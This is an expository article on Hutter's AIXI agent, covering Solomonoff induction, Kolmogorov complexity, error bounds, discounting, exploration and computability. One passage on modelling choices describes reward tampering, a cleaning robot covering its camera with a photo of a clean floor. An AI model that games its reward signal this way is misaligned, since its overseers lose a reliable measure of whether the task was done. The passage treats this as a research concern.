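# Universal artificial intelligence and expected utility: the AIXI agent and its limits

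## Agents, environments and percepts

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general-purpose agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and assumes only that some computer program could generate everything it will experience. It treats each possible program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. It drops programs whose output contradicts its experience, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its definition includes quantities that no program can compute. Researchers still study it because it specifies a general agent completely and they can prove theorems about it.

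Hutter built AIXI from two older theories, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and sequential decision theory. Solomonoff's theory, published in 1964, gives a probability to every possible continuation of a sequence by considering the programs that could have produced it. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a closely related idea in 1965, that the length of the shortest program for an object measures the information in it. Sequential decision theory shows how to plan for the highest expected reward when the planner already knows the true probabilities. Usually the planner does not know them, so in the founding paper of 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter replaced them with Solomonoff's and called the result AIξ (xi), later written AIXI. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial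 Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a gentler account that adds twenty years of further results.

### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. In chess, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward could be 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at every other step. Hutter remarks that an agent that maximized only its next reward would play chess very badly, so the agent has to consider rewards many steps ahead.

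Four definitions turn the loop into mathematics:

- The **history** before step $t$ is everything exchanged so far, $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$.
- A **policy** $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action after each history.
- An **environment** $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each next percept after each history and action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know.
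- The **value** of a policy in an environment is the utility that the policy earns there on average. In the standard setting utility is a sum of rewards.

A policy and an environment together give every history a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and percepts in it. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and otherwise 0, and the right one always gives 0.4. A policy presses left first, then presses left again if the reward was 1 and switches to right if it was 0. The history "left, 1, left, 1" then has probability $1 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The policy's expected reward is 0.5 for the first press plus $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 = 0.45$ for the second, for a total of 0.95. Always pressing left has an expected reward of 1 over the two steps, so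 it is the better policy here, though an agent that did not know the odds would first have to learn them.

Both $\pi$ and $\nu$ take the whole history as input, so the setting is much more general than most of reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from rewards. In textbook problems, the next percept usually depends only on the environment's present state. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lists common assumptions that this theory does not make, including that the agent sees everything relevant, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. For example, an environment can contain a door that locks permanently because a button was pressed at step 3. This generality makes the agent's task harder, since it may have to avoid a trap that it has never seen anyone fall into.

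### Discounting

If the loop never ends, a plain sum of rewards is of little use. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every second step both have an infinite total, and the sum cannot rank them. In 2000 Hutter sidestepped the difficulty with a finite lifetime of $T$ steps. The usual remedy since then is a discount function, which attaches a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to each step such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight still to come at step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

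$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all futures, each weighted by its probability under $\pi$ and $\nu$. (If no weight remains, so that $\Gamma_t = 0$, the value is 0 by convention.)

The standard setting also requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. These two conditions keep the value finite. Since $0 \le r_k \le 1$, each term $\gamma_k r_k$ lies between 0 and $\gamma_k$, so the whole sum lies between 0 and $\Gamma_t$, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ gives a number between 0 and 1. This holds for every possible future, so the average over futures is also between 0 and 1, and the value exists for every policy in every environment. By the same reasoning, ignoring all rewards from step $m$ onwards changes the value by at most $\Gamma_m / \Gamma_t$,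 which goes to 0 as $m$ grows.

The argument fails if rewards are unbounded. For example, if the weights are $\gamma_k = 2^{-k}$, which have a finite sum, and the reward at step $k$ is $2^k$, then every term is 1 and the total is infinite. With bounded rewards, a summable discount and finite sets of actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists in every environment.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the number of steps that carry 99% of the remaining weight is about 99 times the agent's age, so the agent grows more patient as it gets older. In both cases the weight on a given step does not depend on when the agent considers it, so the agent never changes its plan merely because time has passed.

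The theory does not determine the right discount function. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence beyond the human level, points out that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique best solution for tasks without a fixed length, so someone has to choose. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but Leike adds the condition that the environment must be a true probability distribution, in which the chances of the possible next percepts sum to 1. AIXI's own belief does not meet this condition, so the zero point of the reward scale matters.

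### Programs and complexity

The assumption that a program could generate the agent's experience allows for random noise, other learning agents and rules that change over time. Leike argues that the assumption probably holds for the actual universe too, because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only finite information. Most researchers accept this, though the physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known dissenter.

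To weigh programs by length, one needs a fixed machine to run them on. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine is one that can imitate every other, given a suitable program, much as a laptop can run an emulator of an old games console. Fix one universal machine $U$ and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

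$$K(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

A million bits that alternate 0101… have low complexity, since "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look disordered. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because most strings have no short program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs with fewer than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The same measure applies to environments, because each environment that AIXI considers corresponds to a program. An environment's complexity determines its weight in the universal mixture, which is AIXI's belief about the world.

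The invariance theorem bounds how much $K$ depends on the choice of universal machine. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$ for every string $x$. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$. Catt (2022) gives a computer-checked proof in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The constant is negligible for long strings, but it may not be for an agent early in its life. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so a 100-bit interpreter can shift a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, which is more than $10^{30}$. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may well matter in practice.

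$K$ has a more serious defect, which is that no program can compute it. Suppose one could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million. This second program needs the routine for $K$, a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. Say it comes to 10,000 bits in total. It has now printed, with 10,000 bits, a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits. The contradiction shows that the routine for $K$ cannot exist. (If the routine were longer than a million bits, a larger target number would produce the same contradiction.)

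Approximation from one side is still possible. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a function $f$ is lower semicomputable if some program can produce, for each input $x$, a list of estimates that never decrease and that approach $f(x)$. One example is the function that is 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. We start with the estimate 0, run the program, and change the estimate to 1 if it halts. The estimates are right in the end, but while the estimate is 0 nobody can tell whether it is final. We can approximate $2^{-K(x)}$ in the same way by running all programs side by side and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The estimate rises whenever a shorter one turns up, and we can never rule out that some shorter program, still running, will print $x$ later.

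### What an uncomputable agent is for

AIXI can be worth studying even though nobody can build it. Catt compares it to the procedure that solves chess by following every line of play to the end. No machine can carry out that procedure in practice, but it defines perfect play, and practical chess programs grew from attempts to approximate it.

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of a scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. One can try to foresee very capable AI by working down from such a theoretical limit, or by extrapolating from present systems, though later systems may turn out quite different. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine.

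Researchers disagree about how closely AIXI is connected to practice. Catt argues that steadily better approximations of AIXI will eventually lead to practical general intelligence. Leike prefers to read AIXI as a description of what a strong AI would do, without the details of learning and computation, and denies that it prescribes how to build one. By 2016, neural networks already easily outperformed the approximations of AIXI. Developments so far have fit Leike's view better, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

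AIXI is defined with unlimited computing power, so when it does something its designers would not want, a lack of computing power cannot be the cause. The cause must be what the agent maximises, its initial beliefs, or how the definition separates the agent from its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) makes a similar case for studying the model. Because AIXI's definition is completely formal, one can try to prove whether such an agent would manipulate its teacher or tamper with its own reward.

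### Two modelling choices

Most of the trouble in later sections goes back to two decisions in the set-up above.

AIXI's utility depends on its percepts, because the reward reaches the agent as part of its input. Hutter's practical reason for this in 2000 was that humans would eventually be the environment of such a system and would want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong. A reward channel lets them do so without writing down their goals in advance. But it also means that the agent values two worlds equally if they send it the same percepts. If a cleaning robot's reward is high whenever its camera shows a clean floor, then a clean floor and a photograph of one taped over the lens have the same utility. A robot that can rewrite its own percepts can therefore get the reward without cleaning. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces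 the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, which can assign a number to any whole history, but utility still depends only on the agent's actions and percepts.

The framework places the agent outside its environment. In Hutter's original picture, agent and environment are two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or write. The environment can therefore affect the agent only through the percepts it sends, and cannot directly inspect the agent's reasoning, damage the agent or switch it off. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is often false for an agent in the physical world, which is embedded in its environment and runs on hardware that is part of it. For AIXI the separation goes further, because all its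 hypotheses are worlds that a program can at least approximate, while no program can compute AIXI's own exact behaviour. Genewein and colleagues therefore list among the theory's shortcomings that AIXI cannot consider itself part of the world it is reasoning about.

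## How AIXI predicts

To plan, AIXI needs a probability for each percept that might follow each action. It gets these probabilities by extending Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next symbol of a sequence that the predictor observes but cannot influence.

### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a sequence begins 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. Catt points out that these are the first digits of π, but also of the fraction 355/113. Both continue with a 2 and first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 in π and 9 in 355/113. Infinitely many other rules also fit the first six digits. Solomonoff followed Epicurus in keeping every explanation that fits the data, and William of Ockham in preferring the simple ones. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity precisely, and Bayes' rule determines how much each new symbol should shift belief between explanations.

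A hypothesis $\nu$ gives each finite string $x$ a probability $\nu(x)$, the probability that the sequence starts with $x$. Every hypothesis gets a positive starting weight $w_\nu$, and the predictor uses the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

so each extra bit in the complexity $K(\nu)$ halves the starting weight. The probability that the symbol $a$ comes next after $x$ is $\xi(a \mid x) = \xi(xa)/\xi(x)$.

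As an example, suppose there are only three hypotheses, each a program that prints a fixed sequence:

| Program length | Output | Starting weight | Share of belief after 0 | Share of belief after 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 000000… | 1/4 | 8/13 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 010101… | 1/8 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| 5 bits | 011011… | 1/32 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

All three programs print 0 first, so seeing a 0 does not change their relative weights. The mixture then gives another 0 a probability of 8/13, or about 62%. A 1 would instead rule out the two-bit program, leaving weights of 1/8 and 1/32, or odds of 4 to 1 for the three-bit program. Because the mixture still includes both remaining programs, it would give the third symbol an 80% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being 1. If that symbol is 1, the five-bit program gets all the weight.

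A hypothesis can also be probabilistic, in which case a single surprising symbol usually does not eliminate it. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol, then rescales all the weights. Before rescaling, the hypothesis "these are fair coin tosses" therefore loses half its weight at every step, while a program that predicts every symbol correctly loses none. If that program is ten bits longer than the coin-toss hypothesis, it starts with 1/1024 of that hypothesis's weight and catches up after ten correct symbols, one for each extra bit.

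The weights $2^{-K}$ may look arbitrary, but Solomonoff's original definition leads to almost the same predictor without mentioning $K$. Feed the reference machine a stream of coin tosses in place of a program, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output starts with $x$. A given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

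where the sum covers the programs $p$ that make the machine $U$ print $x$, possibly followed by more, and that contain no superfluous bits at the end. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains why this favours simplicity. Take all programs of some large length $l$ as equally likely. If a program needs only its first $\ell$ bits to print $x$, the other $l - \ell$ bits can be anything, so there are $2^{l-\ell}$ versions of it. Shorter programs have more versions, and the preference for them comes from counting. $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor.

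Evidence can confirm an exact law only if the law starts with positive probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow by treating each sunrise as a toss of a coin with unknown bias, with all biases equally plausible at first. After 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, the chance is 1 in 1,826,215. But the probability that the sun will *always* rise remains zero however many sunrises are observed, because it requires one exact bias out of infinitely many, and that bias started with probability zero. In Solomonoff's mixture, "the sun rises every day" is a short program with positive weight, so evidence can confirm it.

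Hutter also found that the mixture assigns a higher probability to disaster on day 1,048,576 than on an ordinary day around that time, because the program "print 1 until day $2^{20}$, then print 0" is short too. Large spikes like this must be rare, because the predictor's total error is bounded.

### The error bound

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff proved the first such limit 14 years after publishing the theory. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states it for any finite set of symbols. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the sequence and $w_\mu$ its starting weight. Then

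$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\, \sum_{a} \big( \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<t}) \big)^2 \right] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The inner sum is the squared error at step $t$ between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. The theorem bounds the total of these errors over an infinite future, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. With $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound is $K(\mu) \ln 2$.

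For a source with a 20-bit program, the total expected squared error is at most $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$. A prediction that puts all its probability on the wrong symbol has a squared error of 2, so the limit equals about seven such errors over the whole sequence. Smaller errors can be more frequent. The expected number of steps at which the predicted probability of a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 is at most $13.9 / 0.1^2$, or about 1,390.

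The three programs above show where the limit comes from. Suppose the five-bit program, which started with a 1/13 share of the belief, is the true source. The sequence then starts 0, 1, 1, and the mixture gives these symbols the probabilities 1, 5/13 and 1/5. Their product is 1/13, the same as the program's starting share. The mixture gives each later symbol probability 1, so the product stays at 1/13.

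In general $\xi$ contains $w_\mu\,\mu$ as one of its terms, so $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x)$ for every string $x$. If the source is deterministic, the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to the actual symbols therefore never falls below $w_\mu$. Each poor prediction shrinks this product, so there cannot be many of them. If $p_t$ is the probability given to the actual symbol at step $t$, then taking logarithms bounds the sum of the terms $-\ln p_t$ by $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Since $1 - p_t \le -\ln p_t$, the total probability given to wrong symbols has the same bound. For a random source the argument works on average, with the expected value of $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ in place of $-\ln p_t$.

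The limit on squared error also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose an uninformed predictor always names the most likely symbol under $\xi$, and an informed predictor always names the most likely symbol under the true $\mu$. If the informed predictor makes $E$ mistakes on average and the total squared error is $S$, the uninformed one makes at most $2S + 2\sqrt{ES}$ more on average. For a 20-bit source that the informed predictor always gets right, the uninformed one makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average. If a 20-bit source is noisy and the informed predictor averages 1,000 mistakes, the uninformed one averages at most about 263 more.

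However, the theorem does not fix when the errors occur, so the next prediction can still be bad after any given number of observations. The limit can also be far too high. Hutter gives the example of a sequence in which every symbol is the same detailed image, whose complexity is a million bits. The theorem allows for nearly a million errors, although anyone who has seen the image a few times expects it again. A sharper theorem covers this case by limiting the errors still to come by the complexity of $\mu$ given the past observations, plus a small term that depends on the number of those observations.

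No program can compute these predictions exactly, and the same is true for any predictor that learns every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, so it fails to learn the sequence.

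The theorem assumes that the true source has positive weight, but Hutter shows that the mixture does about as well as any computable predictor even on an uncomputable source. For example, a coin's bias might be a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule is computable and still learns the bias from the tosses, so the mixture learns it too.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) compare Solomonoff's predictor with a broad class of statistical models that have adjustable parameters. For each model, they construct one program that samples from it, and the program's probabilities match the model's to within a factor of about 5.2 however long the data. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does worse than the model by at most a constant number of bits. Their result also uses the learning coefficient, a statistical quantity that equals half the number of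 parameters in well-behaved models. This coefficient limits how fast the loss from learning the parameters grows with the amount of data. The resulting inequality includes both program length and parameter count, but it is only an upper limit, and other programs may predict the data better.

### Predicting the results of actions

For an agent, what comes next depends on what it does. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ responds with the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$. It is the product of the step-by-step probabilities $\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$. The universal mixture is

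$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all lower semicomputable environments. After each step, the weight of each environment changes in proportion to the probability that it gave to the percept that arrived. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a version with programs in place of probabilities. It sums $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every environment program $q$ that would have answered the agent's past actions with exactly the percepts it received.

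The actions are written after the double bar because they are inputs, and the mixture assigns them no probability. Choosing an action is therefore not evidence for any environment, and only the percept that follows can change the weights. (Agents that also predict their own actions are discussed under embedded agents.) Hutter writes that the actions are "pure spectators" in the convergence proof, which uses the same reasoning as for a sequence. So the total squared error in predicting percepts is again at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

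That total counts only the predictions for actions that the agent actually took. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons in each step. In two possible environments, the left button gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise 0. The right button always gives 0 in the first environment, which has a 3-bit program, and always gives 1 in the second, which has a 5-bit program. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the 3-bit environment. If the agent presses left a million times, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because both environments give every percept the same probability. If the 5-bit environment is the true one, the agent still expects an average reward of 0.2 from a button that always gives 1, even though all its predictions for the left button were perfect. Only pressing the right button can correct this belief, and one press is enough.

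Such an agent does achieve what Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls on-policy value convergence, which means that its estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value over time. This happens because its beliefs about its whole future under that policy become accurate, including the probabilities of events far ahead. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the error in the estimated value is at most the largest error in the probability of any future event. The agent has no such guarantee for policies it does not follow. An agent that keeps trying every action eventually learns what each one does, but whether AIXI keeps trying them depends on how it plans.

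### Programs that stop producing output

Ideally the mixture would contain only environments that always send another percept, so that the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can identify these environments. A program may print a hundred symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Detecting all such programs would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

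A mixture restricted to proper computable distributions would therefore not even be lower semicomputable. In work published in 1970, the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem by also admitting hypotheses that may stop producing symbols. These hypotheses are called semimeasures, and their probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than 1. One program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, including the proper computable distributions, and the mixture of them all is also lower semicomputable.

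To see the effect, replace the five-bit program in the earlier example with one that prints 0, 1 and then nothing more. After 0, 1 the odds are still 4 to 1. The mixture gives a 0 the probability 80%, because the three-bit program prints it, and it gives a 1 the probability zero. The remaining 20% belongs to no symbol at all. In general the missing probability after a string $x$ is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

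which is the probability that the output starts with $x$ and then stops. For an agent the definition is the same, with a sum over the possible next percepts after a given action.

If the true environment never stops, the mixture's missing probability shrinks to zero along the agent's actual history, because the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, which sum to 1. The missing probability may stay large for actions the agent has never tried.

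One can also repair the mixture at each step. Solomonoff's normalisation divides the predicted probabilities by their sum, which in the example raises the probability of a 0 from 80% to 100%. Another repair, by the computer scientist Péter Gács, removes the contribution of every program that eventually stops. Some sequences contain both bits that a program can predict and bits that it cannot. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that the normalised predictor always learns the predictable bits in such sequences, while the unnormalised one can fail to. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable. Standard AIXI does not redistribute it, and whether to interpret it as a chance of death or as ignorance matters when one assigns utility to histories that end.

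### The choice of reference machine

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes $K(\mu)$ by at most the length of an interpreter. If that length is $c$ bits, the bound on total squared error grows by at most $c \ln 2$. With a 100-bit interpreter, the bound for the 20-bit source rises from 13.9 to at most 83.2. The total error is still finite, so the predictions converge even on a badly chosen machine.

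Early predictions have no such protection, and Hutter concedes that they can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter. On a machine where the program for 011011… has 2 bits and the program for 010101… has 7, the odds after 0, 1 are 32 to 1 in favour of 011011…, compared with 4 to 1 against in the earlier example. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same point about starting weights in general, whose effect disappears in the long run but can be significant in the short term.

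Hutter's remedy is to put existing knowledge in front of the data. The predictor then works from a long string $yx$, where $y$ records existing scientific knowledge and $x$ is the short string of new data. On reasonable machines, the choice of machine then makes much less difference. Without this prior knowledge, a pure predictor with a bad machine makes more errors at first and then recovers. An agent may not recover, because a bad early belief can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct the belief.

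## How AIXI chooses actions

The universal mixture gives AIXI a probability for each percept that could follow each action. The agent uses these probabilities to consider all possible futures. It assumes that at each future step it will take the best action available, given what it will have seen by then.

### The AIXI equation

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter writes the whole rule in one line:

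$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest score. The rest is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the program version of the universal mixture, and it gives a weight to one complete sequence of actions and percepts. The equation multiplies this weight by the total reward in the future part of the sequence, though another utility function could replace total reward. The sum over $e_m$ then averages over the possible last percepts, and the maximum selects the best last action. Each maximum and sum further to the left does the same for one step earlier, until only the present action is left to choose.

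The weights do not sum to 1, because past experience has ruled out many programs. Rescaling them would multiply every action's score by the same number, so AIXI would still choose the same action.

The same rule has a recursive form, in which the value of a history depends on the values of histories one step longer. Write $V^*_\xi$ for the highest value that any policy achieves under the mixture $\xi$. With the discount weights $\gamma_t$ and the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$,

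$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big).$$

The bracket contains the next reward plus the value of all later rewards, which the factor $\Gamma_{t+1}$ converts back into a discounted total. A lifetime of $m$ steps is the special case in which every weight is 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards. Hutter relates this formula to the Bellman equation of sequential decision theory, which assigns a value to each state of the world. AIXI's state is the complete history, so no state occurs twice and the agent cannot learn a state's value by returning to it.

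### Exploration in a two-step example

Suppose the agent has two actions. Action $a$ always yields a reward of 0.5. Action $b$ always yields 1 if hypothesis A is true and 0 if hypothesis B is true. The agent gives A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.6.

With one step left, $a$ is worth 0.5 and $b$ is worth $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, so the agent takes $a$.

With two steps left, the agent works backwards from the second step. If it takes $a$ first, it receives 0.5 and learns nothing, because both hypotheses predicted that reward. It then takes $a$ again, for a total of 1.0. If it takes $b$ first, it has a 40% chance of receiving 1, in which case it knows that A is true and takes $b$ again, for a total of 2. It has a 60% chance of receiving 0, in which case it switches to $a$, for a total of 0.5. The expected total is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$, which is more than 1.0, so the agent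 takes $b$ first.

The agent tries the uncertain action $b$ even though it gets no bonus for new information. Taking $b$ lowers the expected reward of the first step by 0.1, but what the agent learns raises the expected reward of the second step from 0.5 to 0.7.

The example also shows why maxima and sums have to alternate. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect 1.0 from $a,a$, 0.9 from either mixed order, and 0.8 from $b,b$, so it would choose $a$ twice. Only an agent that can react to the first percept can expect the total of 1.1.

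The experiment is more attractive when more steps remain. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, $b$ is worth trying whenever the weight of A is above $1/(n+1)$. With nine steps left, a weight just above 10% is enough. If the weight is below the threshold, the agent never tries $b$, even if A is true. So planning produces some exploration, but not always enough, which limits what anyone can prove about AIXI's performance.

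### Horizons and consistent plans

Discounting has the opposite effect to a longer lifetime. If the second reward counts a fraction $\gamma$ as much as the first, then starting with $b$ is worth $0.4 + 0.7\gamma$ and starting with $a$ is worth $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$. The agent starts with $b$ only if $\gamma$ is above one half.

Sometimes the choice of horizon makes no difference. If an agent knows its environment and plays a series of independent games of at most 100 moves, any horizon of 100 moves or more leads to the same choices. In other environments, the horizon can greatly change what the agent does, and a horizon that moves forward as the agent acts can make it abandon its earlier plans.

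Suppose an agent can cash in a voucher once for a reward of 1, after which it receives nothing more. Until then, it receives 0.1 for each step it waits. If the agent always considers exactly the next two rewards, cashing in now is worth 1, and waiting one step before cashing in is worth 1.1. So it waits, planning to cash in at the next step, but then the same calculation applies and it waits again. After ten steps it has collected 1.0 and still holds the voucher. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps would wait nine times and cash in at the last step, for a total of 1.9.

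The first agent changes its plan because its weights change. At step 1 it gives step 3 no weight, but at step 2 it weights steps 2 and 3 equally. Plans stay consistent if the relative weight of any two future steps stays the same as time passes. This condition holds for a fixed lifetime and for the discount functions introduced earlier. Tor Lattimore and Hutter study the general question in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014).

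Removing the horizon can make an agent put off its reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and gets a reward only on holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the initial period of work, and the agent never takes its holiday. Its total reward is zero, the worst possible result. A discount with a finite sum prevents this, because very distant holidays count for little. Hutter prefers the weight $2^{-K(t)}$ for step $t$, which gives a horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

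### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI is uncomputable because no program can compute its probabilities exactly. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, but a computer could do it if it had the probabilities. With two actions, two percepts and 20 steps, it would have to work through $4^{20}$ possible futures, or about a trillion.

An agent might choose correctly from rough probabilities, so that alone does not prove that AIXI's *actions* are uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then a computable environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI initially gives this environment some positive weight $w$. While AIXI acts in it, its estimate of its own policy's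 value approaches the true value of 0, and so eventually falls below $w$. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $w$, and deviating would earn the maximum reward there. AIXI's estimate of the value of deviating is therefore at least $w$, which is higher than its estimate for the policy that was supposed to be optimal.

(For a single fixed lifetime, only finitely many histories matter, so a finite table could hold AIXI's whole policy. The theorem then means that no program can produce the right table for every lifetime.)

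Some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, or comes arbitrarily close to it, even if nobody can tell when the guesses are good enough. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but two obstacles complicate that claim.

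The first obstacle is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, and the program's guess can switch between the actions forever. Either action would do, but confirming that two values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. We can avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is always within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. A program that changes its guess only when another action has a clearly higher estimated value will eventually stop changing it. The tolerance can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the loss in value is small.

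The second obstacle comes from hypotheses that stop producing percepts. Hutter's 2005 book defined the infinite-horizon value as the limit of the $m$-step value as $m$ grows, which counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the book's definition, the second action has the higher value. Under the recursive formula, the first does, because the formula counts every reward the agent receives. The recursive value is also easier to approximate because rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only raise the total.

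The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter found sufficient for agents with an infinite horizon. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts, and a second-level oracle does the same for programs that use a halting oracle.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
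| AIXI, recursive value | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
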